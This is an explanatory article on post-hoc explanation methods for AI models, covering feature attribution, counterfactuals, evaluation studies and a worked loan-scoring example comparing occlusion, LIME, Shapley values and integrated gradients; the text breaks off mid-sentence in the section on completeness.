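# Post-hoc explanation methods for AI systems and the tasks they suit

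## What a post-hoc explanation is, and a loan model to explain

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained AI model gave a particular output, or of how the model behaves in general. A separate procedure produces it after the model has been trained. A bank might use one to tell a refused customer what counted against their application, and an engineer might use one to find out why an image classifier confuses two kinds of animal. Methods for producing these explanations make up the largest part of explainable AI (XAI).

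A model here is a function that turns an input into an output, such as a loan application into a score, a photograph into a label, or a question into a written answer. The input's features are the separate facts that make it up, such as income, debt or the brightness of one pixel. Developers usually choose only the function's general form, and a training procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples.

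That process doesn't require the finished function to make sense, and a good test result isn't evidence that it does. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages held out of training. Their explanation method, LIME, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The word was a misleading cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with that answer.

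### Opaque models and interpretable ones

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings a person cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of arithmetic, are usually opaque because they are complicated. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, is opaque because it is proprietary. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could follow it quite well if its owner published it. Opacity also depends on the person. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish AI developers, subject-matter experts and lay users, and a model that is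 clear to one group may be opaque to another.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculations. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict test, which is whether someone could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. Two models that Rudin describes pass easily. One is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences; otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. The other is a points score with five items, four that add a point and one that subtracts a point. A total of −1 corresponds to an 11.9% risk of arrest within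 three years of release, and a total of 4 to a 95.3% risk. Lenders use such models too. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which gives every feature a fixed weight, and cites interpretability as a reason.

A model's type does not by itself show whether the model is interpretable. Lipton points out that a very long rule list, or a linear model with very many features, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights the words of a text as a network processes them. Some researchers had read the weights directly as explanations, but later work cast doubt on whether those explanations were faithful.

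In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For a complex model, they use an "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original. Rudin, who wants interpretable models to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions, likewise describes an explanation as a second model that replicates most of the first model's behaviour. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) similarly defines an explanation as an approximation based on the black box's recorded inputs and outputs.

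These definitions fit LIME well, but they are too narrow for the field. Some methods use a network's internal numbers as well as its inputs and outputs. Others involve no approximation. For example, a lender can tell a customer what income would have secured the loan. This explains how the decision depended on a fact about the customer, and it can be exactly true without conveying any of the model's internal logic. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) bases its proposal on this difference between explaining what a decision depended on and conveying the model's internal logic.

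### Coverage and access

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, calls an explanation local if it concerns one output and global if it concerns the model's behaviour in general. One is a poor substitute for the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature that matters greatly across the whole model may be irrelevant to a particular case, and vice versa. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of two cat pictures, each with a map of the pixels that mattered to its classification. If the ears are brighter on one map than on the other, the maps don't show how important ears are to the class "cat", and a person would have to inspect many pictures to form a view. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, connects the distinction to what the person asking wants to change. Someone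 who wants a different output needs to know what produced the current one, while someone who wants guarantees about a model's behaviour has to look at its general regularities and the design that produces them.

Methods also differ in what they need from the model. LIME alters the input many times, records the output each time, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the altered inputs closest to the original. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model and is called "model-agnostic". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. This method requires the model's gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Kim and colleagues' method needs the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output.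 The method in Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) needs both gradients and the training data.

The owner of a model can use any of these methods. An outside researcher who can only submit inputs and see outputs is limited to methods that treat the model as a black box, and a refused applicant usually has only one input and one decision. Wachter and colleagues had the applicant in mind when they proposed counterfactual explanations. Owners have reasons to withhold a model's internals, including trade secrets, other people's privacy and the fear that applicants will game the system, and a counterfactual explanation reveals very little about those internals. However, the applicant still needs someone with access to the model to produce the explanation.

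### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a developer trains a second network on explanations written by people, then uses it to explain each output of the original model in a sentence. These sentences will tend to sound right because the network was trained to imitate human explanations, but nothing ensures that they reflect the original model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such a sentence beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

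People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people perform better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though no highlight would have anything to do with how the model reached its answer.

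Matching a model's outputs, which researchers often call fidelity, is also different from matching its calculation. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. ProPublica's model might then predict the scores fairly well and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them.

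No simplified explanation is perfectly faithful. Rudin points out that if it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. She argues that an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, but they want researchers to measure it by degrees and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of similar inputs. This answers Rudin's objection only where somebody can measure faithfulness for the case at hand. LIME allows a partial measurement, since its user can check how well the simple model agrees with the original on the altered inputs. This check compares outputs near the case being explained, so it would not expose an error like ProPublica's.

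### The families of explanation

Six families cover most of what people now call post-hoc explanation.

- Feature attribution gives each input feature a number, meant to say how much that feature contributed to one output. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a patient's sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.
- A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input for which the model would have given a different output. The standard example comes from Wachter and colleagues: an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough.
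- Adversarial probing is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail or show behaviour that ordinary use does not reveal. Lipton mentions an early success, in which researchers altered pictures too slightly for a person to notice and image classifiers then mislabelled them.
- Influential training examples are the items in the training data that did most to produce an output. Koh and Liang ask how a prediction would change if a given item had been missing from the training data, and they estimate the answer without training the model again.
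- Concept-based explanation measures how much a human idea, such as "striped", matters to an output such as "zebra". Kim and colleagues let the user define the idea with a set of example pictures, and then compute the share of zebra pictures for which moving the network's activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score.
- A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer. The model generates the statement in the same way as it generates any other text, so its fluency is no evidence of its faithfulness.

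Explanation in AI is older than these methods. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could list the hand-written rules that contributed to a diagnosis, but a trained network has no such rules. LIME appeared in 2016, and SHAP (the attribution method of Lundberg and Lee), integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations followed in 2017. Afroogh and colleagues credit a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, with turning the subject into an organised field. The European Union also adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016. Many people read it as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but Wachter and colleagues deny that it contains a legally binding one.

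### The loan model

Suppose a lender scores applications by these rules:

- every applicant starts with 30 points;
- each year in the current job adds 2 points, up to five years;
- an income of at least $40,000 adds 15 points;
- an income of at least $40,000 together with a debt of at most $10,000 adds 20 more.

The lender grants a loan at 60 points. One applicant has just been refused, and a reference customer, whose application succeeded, serves for comparison.

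| | Applicant | Reference customer |
|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 1 | 5 |
| Income | $32,000 | $45,000 |
| Debt | $15,000 | $8,000 |
| Starting points | 30 | 30 |
| Points for years in job | 2 | 10 |
| Points for income | 0 | 15 |
| Points for income and low debt together | 0 | 20 |
| Score | 32 | 75 |
| Decision | Refused | Granted |

Attribution methods explain a case by comparing it with something else, called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to the way people assign blame, which involves considering what would have happened without the cause. They use a black image as the baseline for a network that recognises objects. In the loan example, the reference customer is the baseline, so an attribution has to account for the 43-point difference between the refused applicant's score of 32 and the reference customer's 75.

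Anyone can work through this model by hand, so it needs no post-hoc explanation. Its rules are shown here only so that the reader can check explanations against them, whereas a real applicant might see just the refusal.

Years in the job can change an applicant's score by up to 10 points, but they never change the decision. An applicant who earns less than $40,000 can score at most 40. One who earns enough but has more than $10,000 of debt can score at most 55, and one with enough income and low debt scores at least 65, even in the first weeks of a job. An explanation can therefore correctly list years in the job among the reasons for the applicant's score of 32, but listing them among the reasons for the refusal is hard to defend.

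## Stating the task and testing a method against it

Suppose a compliance officer at the lender asks whether an applicant's years in the job ever change a loan decision. An attribution might correctly assign that feature 8 of the 43 points between the refused applicant's score and the reference customer's. It would still mislead the officer, because the feature never changes a decision. People can avoid this kind of mistake by deciding what question they need answered before they choose a method.

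### Writing the task down

The work goes in this order:

1. Write down who is asking, such as a developer, a regulator, a refused applicant or a doctor reading a scan.
2. Write down the exact question, including the output it concerns. "Why is my score 32?" and "Why did you refuse me?" are different questions about the same application.
3. Write down the action that depends on the answer, such as cleaning the training data, filing a complaint or overruling the model.
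4. Write down what access the explainer has: the model's internals, unlimited queries or a single decision.
5. Write down whether the explainer and the recipient want the same thing. A lender that fears a lawsuit may prefer the most harmless of several true explanations.
6. State what a right answer would be, precisely enough that someone could show an answer to be wrong.
7. Choose a method whose output has the form of that answer.
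8. Test the method on cases with a known answer, and compare it with a trivial alternative such as querying the model directly.

The compliance officer's exact question is whether any applicant's decision would change if only the years in the job changed. The officer can run the model as often as necessary, and a right answer is either "no" or an example of such an applicant. The trivial alternative is to take a thousand past applications and run each with every whole number of years from zero to five. None of those 6,000 queries would change a decision. This test is limited to the applications the officer tried, but an attribution method would still have to take less work or be more reliable to be worth using here.

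Some systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They argue that explanation is needed when the formal statement of a problem leaves something out. For instance, a lender may want a fair model but be unable to write down everything it means by "fair".

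### Explanations as diagnostics

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose that researchers treat explanation methods as diagnostic tools. An X-ray can show a broken bone and a heart-rate monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor "understand" a patient's overall health. Goals such as "debugging" and "trust" are too broad in the same way. They therefore separate a method's technical objective, such as finding a small change to the input that alters the output, from its target use case, which is a specific fact that somebody needs to know about a model.

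In an example from Chen and colleagues, a data scientist wants to debug a system that detects objects in pictures. After some discussion, she narrows this to a specific worry, that the system may be reporting a tennis racket because there is a person in the picture. A team can test an explanation method on this task by training some models with the fault and some without it, then seeing whether people who use the method can tell which are which. Chen and colleagues also want the team to show first that conventional tools are not enough. They cite a study by Bansal and colleagues of people working with AI advice, in which displaying the model's confidence was competitive with dedicated explanation methods.

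Researchers have established few links between explanation methods and their uses, which is why a cloud sits between the two in one diagram of the field. The pairings below are therefore hypotheses, and the last column gives a way to test each one.

| Task | Question | Candidate explanation | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | What is the model relying on when it makes this mistake? | Feature attribution, influential training examples or concept-based explanation | Plant a known fault and see whether users find it |
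| Auditing for unknown failures | Where does the model fail in ways that nobody has listed? | Adversarial probing | Compare the confirmed failures with those from random testing on the same budget |
| Recourse | What could I change to get a better decision? | Counterfactual explanation, limited to changes the person can make | Submit the changed application |
| Contesting a decision | Did the decision depend on a wrong fact or an improper ground? | Counterfactual explanation for the disputed fact | Correct the fact and run the model again |
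| Weighing advice | Should I follow this output in this case? | Feature attribution or similar past cases | Compare people's decisions with those they make from the output alone |
| Learning about the world | Does this factor affect the real outcome? | Feature attribution, as a source of ideas only | Run an experiment or a causal study outside the model |

The task of learning about the world needs the most caution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists claims that applied papers have made from attributions, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Standard methods don't support such a claim without strong extra assumptions. They offer even less support for conclusions about what causes people to default on loans, since a model can predict defaults from features that correlate with them but don't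 cause them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a grid that would show which methods suit which tasks. Its rows are real tasks, its columns are methods, and each cell records how well the method worked for the task. Filling the grid would take a lot of work, because each cell needs an experiment in a real application. They hope that tasks share a few underlying factors, such as how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and whether the question concerns one case or the whole model. Researchers could then study those factors in simpler experiments and predict which methods suit a new task.

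### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort such experiments into three levels. The most direct experiments have real users do a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with and without the explanation. Cheaper experiments give lay people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. In "forward simulation", for example, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. At the third level, researchers compute a formal proxy for quality without participants, such as how few features an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

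Their main rule is that a claim should match its evaluation. Someone who claims a method helps doctors has to test it with doctors or on a closely related task. *What's your Use Case?* applies similar reasoning to large language models. It breaks the goal of a detailed causal account of a model into separate claims, each of which needs its own evaluation method.

Results from simplified tasks don't always carry over to actual decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that neither people's success at using explanations to predict a model's output nor their opinions of the explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them make a decision.

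In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on a real fraud-detection task. They worked with an online retailer whose model approves low-risk transactions, declines high-risk ones and sends most of those in between to human analysts. Three professional analysts judged 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions. Two control conditions instead listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

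The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would cost the retailer. An approved fraud counted as a loss of three times the transaction's value, and a blocked legitimate sale as a loss of 0.8 times its value. The times below include a ten-minute penalty for each transaction that an analyst passed to a senior colleague.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Mean time per decision |
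|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP (SHAP for tree-based models) | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for trees) | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

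No explanation significantly changed the losses compared with the score alone, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Yet the analysts reported being sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, up from 24% with only the score.

An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, with the same retailer and analysts, reported that explanations improved accuracy. Half the transactions in its sample were fraudulent, compared with a real rate of 15%, and it counted every mistake equally. The choice of measure matters. In the later study, the model's score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% but reduced the revenue lost by only 0.6 percentage points, because the mistakes it prevented were mostly the less costly ones.

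The study had only three analysts, and Amarasinghe and colleagues ran the explanation conditions one after another, with the random and irrelevant features last. By then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. The study is good evidence against a large benefit in this job, but it can't exclude a small one, and the result doesn't hold for every job. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that heatmaps explaining an AI's score improved performance in two randomised experiments, one with factory workers inspecting electronic products and one with radiologists looking for lung lesions. In both, the comparison group saw the same score without the heatmap.

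### An algorithm in place of the user

Because experiments with people are slow and costly, researchers usually test only a few explanation methods, often the most popular ones. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) suggests screening the candidates first with simulated evaluations, or SimEvals. The researcher writes questions with known answers and pairs each with what a participant would see, such as the input, the model's output and the explanation. A separate machine-learning model, called the agent, trains on some of the questions and then answers new ones. If the agent does much better with one explanation than with another, the first contains more information about the answer.

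Chen and colleagues tried this on three questions. For one, forward simulation, they compared the agent with people in an existing study by Hase and Bansal. The agent's accuracy was 88.7% without an explanation and 100% with LIME, while people's accuracy was 70.7% and 81.9%. For the other two, they recruited 20 online workers for each type of explanation.

In one of these experiments, participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and had to say whether the prediction would rise if the length increased. In the other, they had to decide whether a model that predicts incomes had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age replaced the true age of 10% of the high earners. The candidates included LIME, SHAP and a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table gives the share of correct answers.

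| Shown with the model's output | Price question: agent | Price question: people | Data fault: agent | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| Nothing more | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was the only explanation that helped people with the price question, but it did not significantly help them find the data fault. SHAP was among the best for finding the fault. The price result makes sense because a SHAP value describes how much a feature's present value contributed compared with a baseline, and that can be positive even where increasing the feature would lower the prediction. LIME fits a simple model around the case, so its weights come much closer to showing how the prediction would change if the length increased. These results strongly support choosing a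 method by the question, although both experiments were small and used simplified tasks.

The agent's accuracy predicts people's accuracy poorly, and Chen and colleagues warn against using it that way. It measures the information in an explanation, but people also have to notice that information and interpret it correctly. In pilot experiments, participants had trouble when items had three or more features, so the researchers gave the furniture only two measurements. When the researchers explained in the instructions that a positive score meant a measurement contributed to a high price, many participants concluded that increasing the measurement would raise the price. The researchers explained less in the final instructions so that participants would learn from feedback.

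SimEvals also don't measure faithfulness, so researchers need to check it separately. Their most practical use may be to show when the trivial alternative is enough. In a further test, the agent tried to detect whether a classifier of dog breeds had learned from mislabelled pictures. It was right more than 95% of the time when given the picture and the predicted breed, but only 50–65% of the time when given the picture and a map of the important pixels.

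Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to the fraud data in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies*. Their agents lost between 7.1% and 10.3% of possible revenue with the three explanation methods and 9.7% with the score alone, and the margins of error overlapped. This agrees with the result for the human analysts, but that result is easy to match because each agent had only 1,000 transactions to learn from and 500 for testing. On individual transactions, the agents predicted the analysts' decisions only moderately well, and no better than the retailer's fraud score. Martin and colleagues recommend SimEvals for choosing which explanations to test with people, but say that the tests with people are still necessary.

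### Fit between the presentation and the task

An explanation can fail because it lacks the necessary information or because people can't use the information in the form given. SimEvals help separate these causes. SHAP values gave even the agent little help with the price question, so the information was mostly missing. LIME gave the agent nearly everything it needed, yet people got about 30% of the answers wrong.

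Cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, predicts that people perform better when the form of the information matches the task. Haag (2026) explains in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* that people form a mental picture of the problem from both the task and the presentation, and use that picture to work out a solution. If the task and presentation don't match, people first have to convert the information, which takes effort and can introduce mistakes. *Adaptive cognitive fit* (2022) notes that researchers have mostly tested the theory by measuring accuracy and speed, and that it deals with spatial and symbolic tasks. A graph suits a spatial task, such as seeing which of two debts is growing faster, and a table suits a symbolic one, such as looking up what someone owed in March.

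On this theory, a heatmap should suit a radiologist looking for a lesion, because both the task and the explanation concern locations in an image. A list of six weighted features may suit a fraud analyst less well. The analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study said in interviews they wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so they would not have to scan the whole transaction. Poor fit is a plausible reason for the study's results, but nobody tested it by changing how the explanations were presented.

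The theory also implies that no type of explanation should be best for all tasks. In his meta-analysis, Haag found that the type of explanation alone had no significant effect on how much explanations helped. This result is compatible with cognitive fit but does little to confirm it, because many experiments in this field compare types of explanation without considering how well each matches the task.

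### Scoring the task, the model and the data together

The best method can depend on the model and the data as well as the task. In *Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security*, Lukas and Garcia (2024) trained four kinds of model to recognise malicious network traffic from 38 features. They then scored LIME, SHAP, Anchors (which produces if-then rules), RISE (which hides random parts of the input and records the effect) and a random baseline.

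The researchers gave each task its own measure. For understanding a model, they altered features in the explanation's order of importance and counted the steps until the model's output changed. For improving a model, they removed the features ranked lowest in the explanation, retrained the model and measured the change in its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy for rare classes. For stealing a model, they used the explanations to choose queries, trained a copy on the model's outputs and measured how well the copy agreed with the original.

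No method did best in every test, and some did worse than chance. On one type of tree-based model, when the researchers replaced features with a value outside the normal range, SHAP's order took 35.0 steps to change the output, while a random order took only 27.5. When they used each feature's median as the replacement, SHAP's order took 1.004 steps, the fewest of any method. Removing the features that SHAP ranked lowest raised a neural network's F1 score by 17.5% but lowered the score of a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, by 21.0%. Removing features at random lowered the support vector machine's score by only 5.2%.

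These results rely on formal proxies and come from one collection of traffic. A low number of steps shows that an explanation found influential features, but not that it would help a security analyst understand the model. Even so, the results give practical reasons to repeat the test whenever the model or the data changes, and to include a random baseline. Without one, a reader could rank SHAP and Anchors on the tree-based model without learning that both did worse than chance.

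### What a study of attributions should report

A difference as small as the replacement value can reverse a result, so readers need to know such choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses feature attributions. They offer it to authors and reviewers as a proposal, and it is not an agreed standard. The items fall into three groups:

- On the question, authors report the model and the exact output they are explaining, what counts as a feature and how they display the results, and the baseline.
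- On the method, they report how it represents a missing feature, which path or sampling scheme it uses, which mathematical guarantees it has, and how large its approximation error is.
- On the evidence, they report a sanity check, at least one measure of faithfulness or stability (ideally one of each), and the known failure modes that could apply. In a sanity check, the researcher scrambles the model's parameters or its training labels and expects the explanation to change.

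Their example is a credit-risk model with 14 features, which they explain with TreeSHAP and a baseline of 1,000 training records. Under "failure modes", they report that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 and that this way of computing SHAP values understates their joint effect. A loan officer who saw only the attributions could not know that.

Completing all ten items makes attributions easier to reproduce and interpret. However, none of the items covers who needed the explanation, how they would use it, or whether it worked better than a simple query. That information has to come from the task statement and the test against a trivial alternative.

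## Computing feature attributions

Occlusion, the gradient, LIME, Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) and integrated gradients are five ways to calculate a feature attribution. In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the case to explain, b is the baseline, M is the number of features and i is any one feature. In the loan example, f is the score, x is the refused applicant, b is the reference customer and M is 3.

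Most of these calculations use mixed inputs, which combine values from the case and the baseline. The loan example has eight combinations, two of which describe the real people.

| Values taken from the applicant (the rest from the reference customer) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| Job | 67 |
| Income | 40 |
| Debt | 55 |
| Job and income | 32 |
| Job and debt | 47 |
| Income and debt | 40 |
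| All three | 32 |

The applicant's shorter time in the job lowers the score by 8 points in every combination. The applicant's income, however, lowers it by 35 points when debt is low but only 15 when debt is high, because high debt already removes the 20-point bonus for having both higher income and low debt. The methods differ mostly in how they divide those 20 points.

### Occlusion and the gradient

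Occlusion replaces one feature of the case at a time and records the difference:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline value)

Here aᵢ is the attribution of feature i. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this idea to images by moving a grey square across an image and monitoring the classifier's output. This tested whether the classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings.

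If the applicant had the reference customer's five years in the job, the score would rise from 32 to 40, so job gets −8. With the reference customer's income, the score would be 47, so income gets −15. With the reference customer's debt, it would still be 32, so debt gets 0. These numbers add up to −23, although the two scores differ by 43. Giving the reference customer one of the applicant's values at a time instead produces −8, −35 and −20. These add up to −63 because this method counts the loss of the bonus twice.

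The gradient method simply uses the output's rate of change with each feature:

wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, calculated at x

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using the gradient as an explanation by noting that, for images close to a given one, a network's score is approximately a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient as its weights. They ignored the gradient's sign, kept the largest value among each pixel's colour channels, and obtained a "saliency map" in one backward pass. When they used such maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from image labels, not object locations, so the maps did contain real information about where the objects were.

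For the loan applicant, the gradient is 2 points per year for job and 0 for both income and debt, since a slightly higher income or lower debt would not change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues object to the plain gradient because a model can be flat around the case even when its output there is very different from the baseline output. Multiplying each gradient by the difference between the applicant and the reference customer puts the results in points, but they are only −8 for job and 0 for both income and debt.

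### LIME

LIME covers a wider region around the case than the gradient does. It fits a simple model, normally linear, to the AI system's outputs for many altered copies of the case, and the simple model's coefficients are the attributions. To make the copies, LIME divides the case into parts, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels (superpixels), and masks random sets of them.

In symbols, LIME chooses the linear model g that minimises

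Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(s))² + Ω(g), where g(s) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢsᵢ and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The first sum runs over the altered copies z. The list s has a 1 for each part that a copy keeps and a 0 for each part switched off, φ₀ is a constant, and φᵢ is the attribution of part i. D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood, so a larger σ gives distant copies more influence. Ω is a complexity penalty that Ribeiro and colleagues use to limit the explanation to K parts. Their algorithm selects K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients by least squares.

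For the loan, "switched off" can mean "replaced by the reference customer's value", and there are only eight combinations, so the fit can use them all. Suppose D² is the number of features replaced and σ is 1. The applicant's own case then has a weight of 1, and copies with one, two and three replacements have weights of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. The fit gives −8 for job, −20.4 for income and −5.4 for debt. It predicts a score of 30.6 for the applicant, whose real score is 32.

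These results depend on the width σ. As σ shrinks, the attributions approach −15 for income and 0 for debt, as in occlusion. As σ grows, they approach −25 and −10. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME because its users have to choose such settings by rule of thumb.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a model, the calculation starts at the baseline and replaces the features one at a time with their values in the case being explained. The change in the output after each replacement is that feature's contribution. This contribution depends on the order of replacement, so the feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order.

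| Order of replacement | Job | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, income, debt | −8 | −35 | 0 |
| Job, debt, income | −8 | −15 | −20 |
| Income, job, debt | −8 | −35 | 0 |
| Income, debt, job | −8 | −35 | 0 |
| Debt, job, income | −8 | −15 | −20 |
| Debt, income, job | −8 | −15 | −20 |
| **Average** | **−8** | **−25** | **−10** |

The averages add up to −43, exactly the difference between the two scores. The general formula is

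φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when those features take their values from the case. The second bracket is the effect of adding feature i to S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. An exclamation mark denotes a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, with 0! equal to 1. For debt, the sum is ⅓ × (−20) + ⅙ × (−20) = −10. The first term applies when no feature has been replaced before debt, and the second when only job has. The terms in which income has already been replaced are 0.

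SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's application of this formula to machine learning. They define v(S) as the output one would expect while knowing only the features in S. In practice the baseline is therefore usually a set of records, called the background data, rather than one customer. Their KernelSHAP method obtains the same values by LIME's kind of regression, with no complexity penalty and with these weights:

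π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of features that keep the case's values, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the M features. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to match the baseline and the case exactly. In the loan example, the six mixed applications each have a weight of ⅓, and the regression again gives −8, −25 and −10.

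### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid the problem of a flat region by adding up gradients along a path. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case, changing all the features together:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

IGᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and α is the fraction of the path covered, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The integral is the average gradient along the path, which a computer approximates by averaging the gradients at separate points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the difference in output between the case and the baseline, and to add more points if they don't.

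The loan score jumps at $40,000 of income and $10,000 of debt, but the method requires a model without jumps, so suppose a very steep ramp replaces each one. On the line from the reference customer to the applicant, debt rises above $10,000 after 29% of the way and income falls below $40,000 after 38%. Because debt crosses its threshold first, the method attributes the loss of the whole 20-point bonus to debt. The attributions are −8 for job, −15 for income and −20 for debt.

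A small change to the baseline can reverse this. If the reference customer owed $5,000 instead of $8,000, their score would still be 75 and the Shapley values would be the same. But debt would pass $10,000 only halfway along the path, after income had fallen below its threshold, so integrated gradients would attribute −35 to income and 0 to debt.

### Completeness and linearity

With the original reference customer, the five methods give these results, in points:

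| Method | Job | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference from baseline | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Occlusion | −8 | −15 | 0 | −23 |
| LIME, with σ = 1 | −8 | −20.4 | −5.4 | −33.8 |
| Shapley values | −8 | −25 | −10 | −43 |
| Integrated gradients, with steep ramps | −8 | −15 | −20 | −43 |

Only Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the output minus the baseline output:

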